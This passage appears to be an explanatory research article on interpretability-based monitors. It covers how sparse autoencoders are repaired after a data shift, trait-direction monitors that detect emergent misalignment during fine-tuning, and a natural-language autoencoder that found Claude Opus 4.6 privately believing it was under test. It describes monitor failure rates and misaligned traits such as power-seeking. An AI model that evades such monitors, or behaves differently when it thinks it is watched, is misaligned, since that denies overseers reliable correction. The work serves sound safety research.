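Lim and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B with recent web text, financial filings and HaluEval, a collection of prompts that induce false answers. The table shows the HaluEval results for TopK SAEs. Output drop is the normalized fall in the model's score for its answer when the researchers remove the top 32 latents, and higher is better. Loss change is how much next-token loss changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

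| Method | New data | Output drop, GPT-2 | Loss change, GPT-2 | Output drop, Pythia | Loss change, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE, unchanged | None | 1.134 | 0.041 | 1.425 | 0.025 |
| Fine-tune the old SAE | 5M tokens | 1.155 | 0.022 | 1.880 | 0.017 |
| Train a new SAE | 100M tokens | 1.276 | 0.030 | 1.855 | 0.021 |
| Add a residual SAE | 100M tokens | 1.243 | 0.045 | 1.830 | 0.017 |
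| Train on the model's own text | 100M tokens | 1.082 | 0.028 | 1.678 | 0.051 |
| Rotate and refit | 2,048 activations | 1.303 | 0.002 | 1.885 | 0.016 |

The rotation did at least as well as training a new SAE in most tests, and took under three seconds, while training took up to four hours. But the unchanged SAEs already fitted the new text fairly well, so there was little to repair. On Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model with a public SAE, the gains were small. The output drop rose from 0.789 to 0.794, and the loss change fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

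The geometric explanation is also less secure than the results. An SAE with 32 times as many latents as dimensions doesn't project activations onto $r$ directions, so the bounds don't apply directly to its reconstruction error. For GPT-2 transcoders (related tools that predict a component's output from its input), the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero but lowered the output drop from 0.74 to 0.44. The refit alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised the output drop to 0.85. Using both raised the output drop to 0.96, the best result, so the rotation helped, but mainly as a starting point for the refit.

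### Why unchanged activations can have a changed meaning

The encoder stays fixed, so every latent fires on the same passages as strongly as before. But the labels may no longer be accurate. As Lim and colleagues warn, "Preserving feature activations does not ensure unchanged semantics or causal effects." A latent's meaning and effects also depend on its decoder direction, which the method changes.

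In one of their examples, a prompt where GPT-2 should predict "American", they compared how three latents contributed to the scores of nationality words and unrelated words. Together, the latents favored the unrelated words by 0.55 with the old decoder and the nationality words by 1.39 with the new one, although their activations were identical. A label that describes what a latent does to the output might therefore be right for only one of the decoders.

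The method changes nothing for a monitor that reads latent values. If the "apology" latent had 20% recall on policy outputs before the repair, it still has 20% recall afterwards. The DIF test would also give the same result, because it doesn't use the decoder.

The refit can hide a wrong label. Suppose the "apology" latent has begun to fire mainly before refusals. Least squares will move its direction towards the information about refusal in the activations at those moments. Reconstruction will improve, and removing the latent may have a larger effect on the output, but the label will still be "apology". Researchers should therefore establish what a latent responds to before they refit its direction.

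### Training on other text or adding latents

The alternatives in the table change more than the decoder. One is to train a new SAE on text the model writes itself. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that text from elsewhere may contain material the model never learned to process, so an SAE trained on it may learn features that reveal little about the model. The researchers prompted each model with only the start-of-document token, let it generate text freely, and trained SAEs on about 100 million tokens of that text.

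They compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text and 13% to 22% when trained on instruction datasets. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text had a clear advantage over only one of the three instruction datasets. Ordinary web text usually gave slightly more consistent latents than the model's own text did. But the SAEs trained on the model's own text were better for simple classification tasks in 12 of 18 cases, so ranking the training texts by consistency gives a different result from ranking them by classification performance.

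Cho and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned models, and their procedure would need to change for an assistant, because text that an assistant writes without a prompt may be quite unlike its replies to users. Its replies to real user messages would be closer to what a monitor reads, but an SAE trained only on those replies could still lack latents for rare dangerous requests.

Another option is to keep the old SAE and add a second one. In 2025, Koriagin and colleagues proposed training the second SAE on text from the new domain to predict what the first fails to reconstruct, then adding their outputs. The old latents keep their values and directions, and only the new latents need labels. This method suits a dictionary that lacks a concept, such as refusal. It doesn't correct an old latent whose label has become wrong, and the results for GPT-2 show that it doesn't always improve the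 fit.

Fine-tuning the old SAE lets both the encoder and decoder adapt. A latent usually keeps its index, but this training can change when it fires, so the researcher needs a null step to measure how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

### Keeping old and new readings comparable

The more of an SAE someone changes, the better it can fit, but the less its readings can be compared with earlier ones:

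| Repair | What changes | What remains comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | When the alarm sounds | All latent values |
| Rotate and refit the decoder | Decoder directions | Latent values, but not their effects |
| Add a residual SAE | New latents only | Old latents' values and directions |
| Fine-tune the SAE | Encoder and decoder | Index numbers, with no guarantee of meaning |
| Train a new SAE | Everything | Nothing without matching |

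Training a new SAE from scratch can lose most of the labels. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, two SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in their seeds shared 9% to 11% of their latents. Those SAEs saw only 150 million tokens, and longer training would probably increase the overlap. Even so, anyone who replaces an SAE should expect to relabel and retest the latents they rely on.

Running the old and new versions of an SAE on the same text for a while helps separate the effect of the refit from changes in the messages or the model. Test publishers sometimes do the same when they replace an exam, by having some people take both versions. Suppose a latent fired on 2.0% of messages in March and its refitted version fires on 3.1% in April. If the old version fires on 2.4% of the April messages, then 0.4 points of the rise come from the messages or the model and 0.7 points from the refit.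 Without the old version, the whole 1.1 points would look like a change in behavior.

### Monitoring a model while it trains

Comparability matters most when someone tracks a model through fine-tuning, because each checkpoint has to be measured on the same scale. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed directions with SAE latents for tracking models this way. Emergent misalignment is the broad malicious behavior that OpenAI's "toxic persona" study examined.

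They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model some system prompts that expressed it and others that contradicted it. The difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts was the trait's direction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

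They then trained a separate predictor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The predictor used the seven movements to estimate the share of misaligned answers. The training data came from four fine-tuning datasets, and the test data from three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The test had 217 dangerous checkpoints and 251 safe ones:

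| What the predictor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

This was a weak test of SAEs. Each SAE had only 256 latents, fewer than a tenth of the activation's dimensions, while the dictionary in the "toxic persona" study had 2.1 million. Each also trained for only a few seconds on a small sample, and the predictor had to choose among the 256 latents using only 156 calibration checkpoints per model. The result shows that a few directions chosen for the purpose can beat a small, generic dictionary, but not that they would beat a good one.

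The monitor's alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The monitor is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to run a slower test of the model's behavior.

In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Harmless training also moved the activations a long way, 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama. But the predictor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, so it was measuring more than how much the model had changed.

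The monitor's failures in new settings needed different repairs. The predictors had learned from models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. On models fine-tuned in full, they still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the old threshold. A new threshold might fix much of that. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a predictor trained on the smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. It still missed 38% with the best threshold that kept false alarms below 10%, while a predictor retrained on the larger model's own checkpoints missed 16%. When fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned, recalibration did not produce a reliable monitor.

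None of this tests whether the trait labels kept their meaning. Each trait's importance differed greatly between models, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating the seven directions as separate measures of behavior. A predictor calibrated against behavior can work even if its inputs are mislabeled. But someone who interprets movement along the "honesty" direction as a loss of honesty is relying on the label and would have to test it.

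### How far developers rely on these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes a growing practical need for such monitors, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. The team has moved from trying to explain networks completely towards safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, including catching misaligned behavior during training and deployment and investigating incidents afterwards.

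According to Lindsey, the concern that models may not write down all their reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. A latent with imperfect recall can still be acceptable in a monitor that runs alongside other checks, as long as those checks don't miss the same cases.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

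This design writes a new description each time, so it has no fixed labels to go out of date. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, just as an SAE's loss has no term for meaning, so the descriptions could become less accurate on new text or after further training of the model. Researchers could test this with the same rated passages, treating "the description mentions an apology" as the item and comparing how often descriptions mention one in each source.
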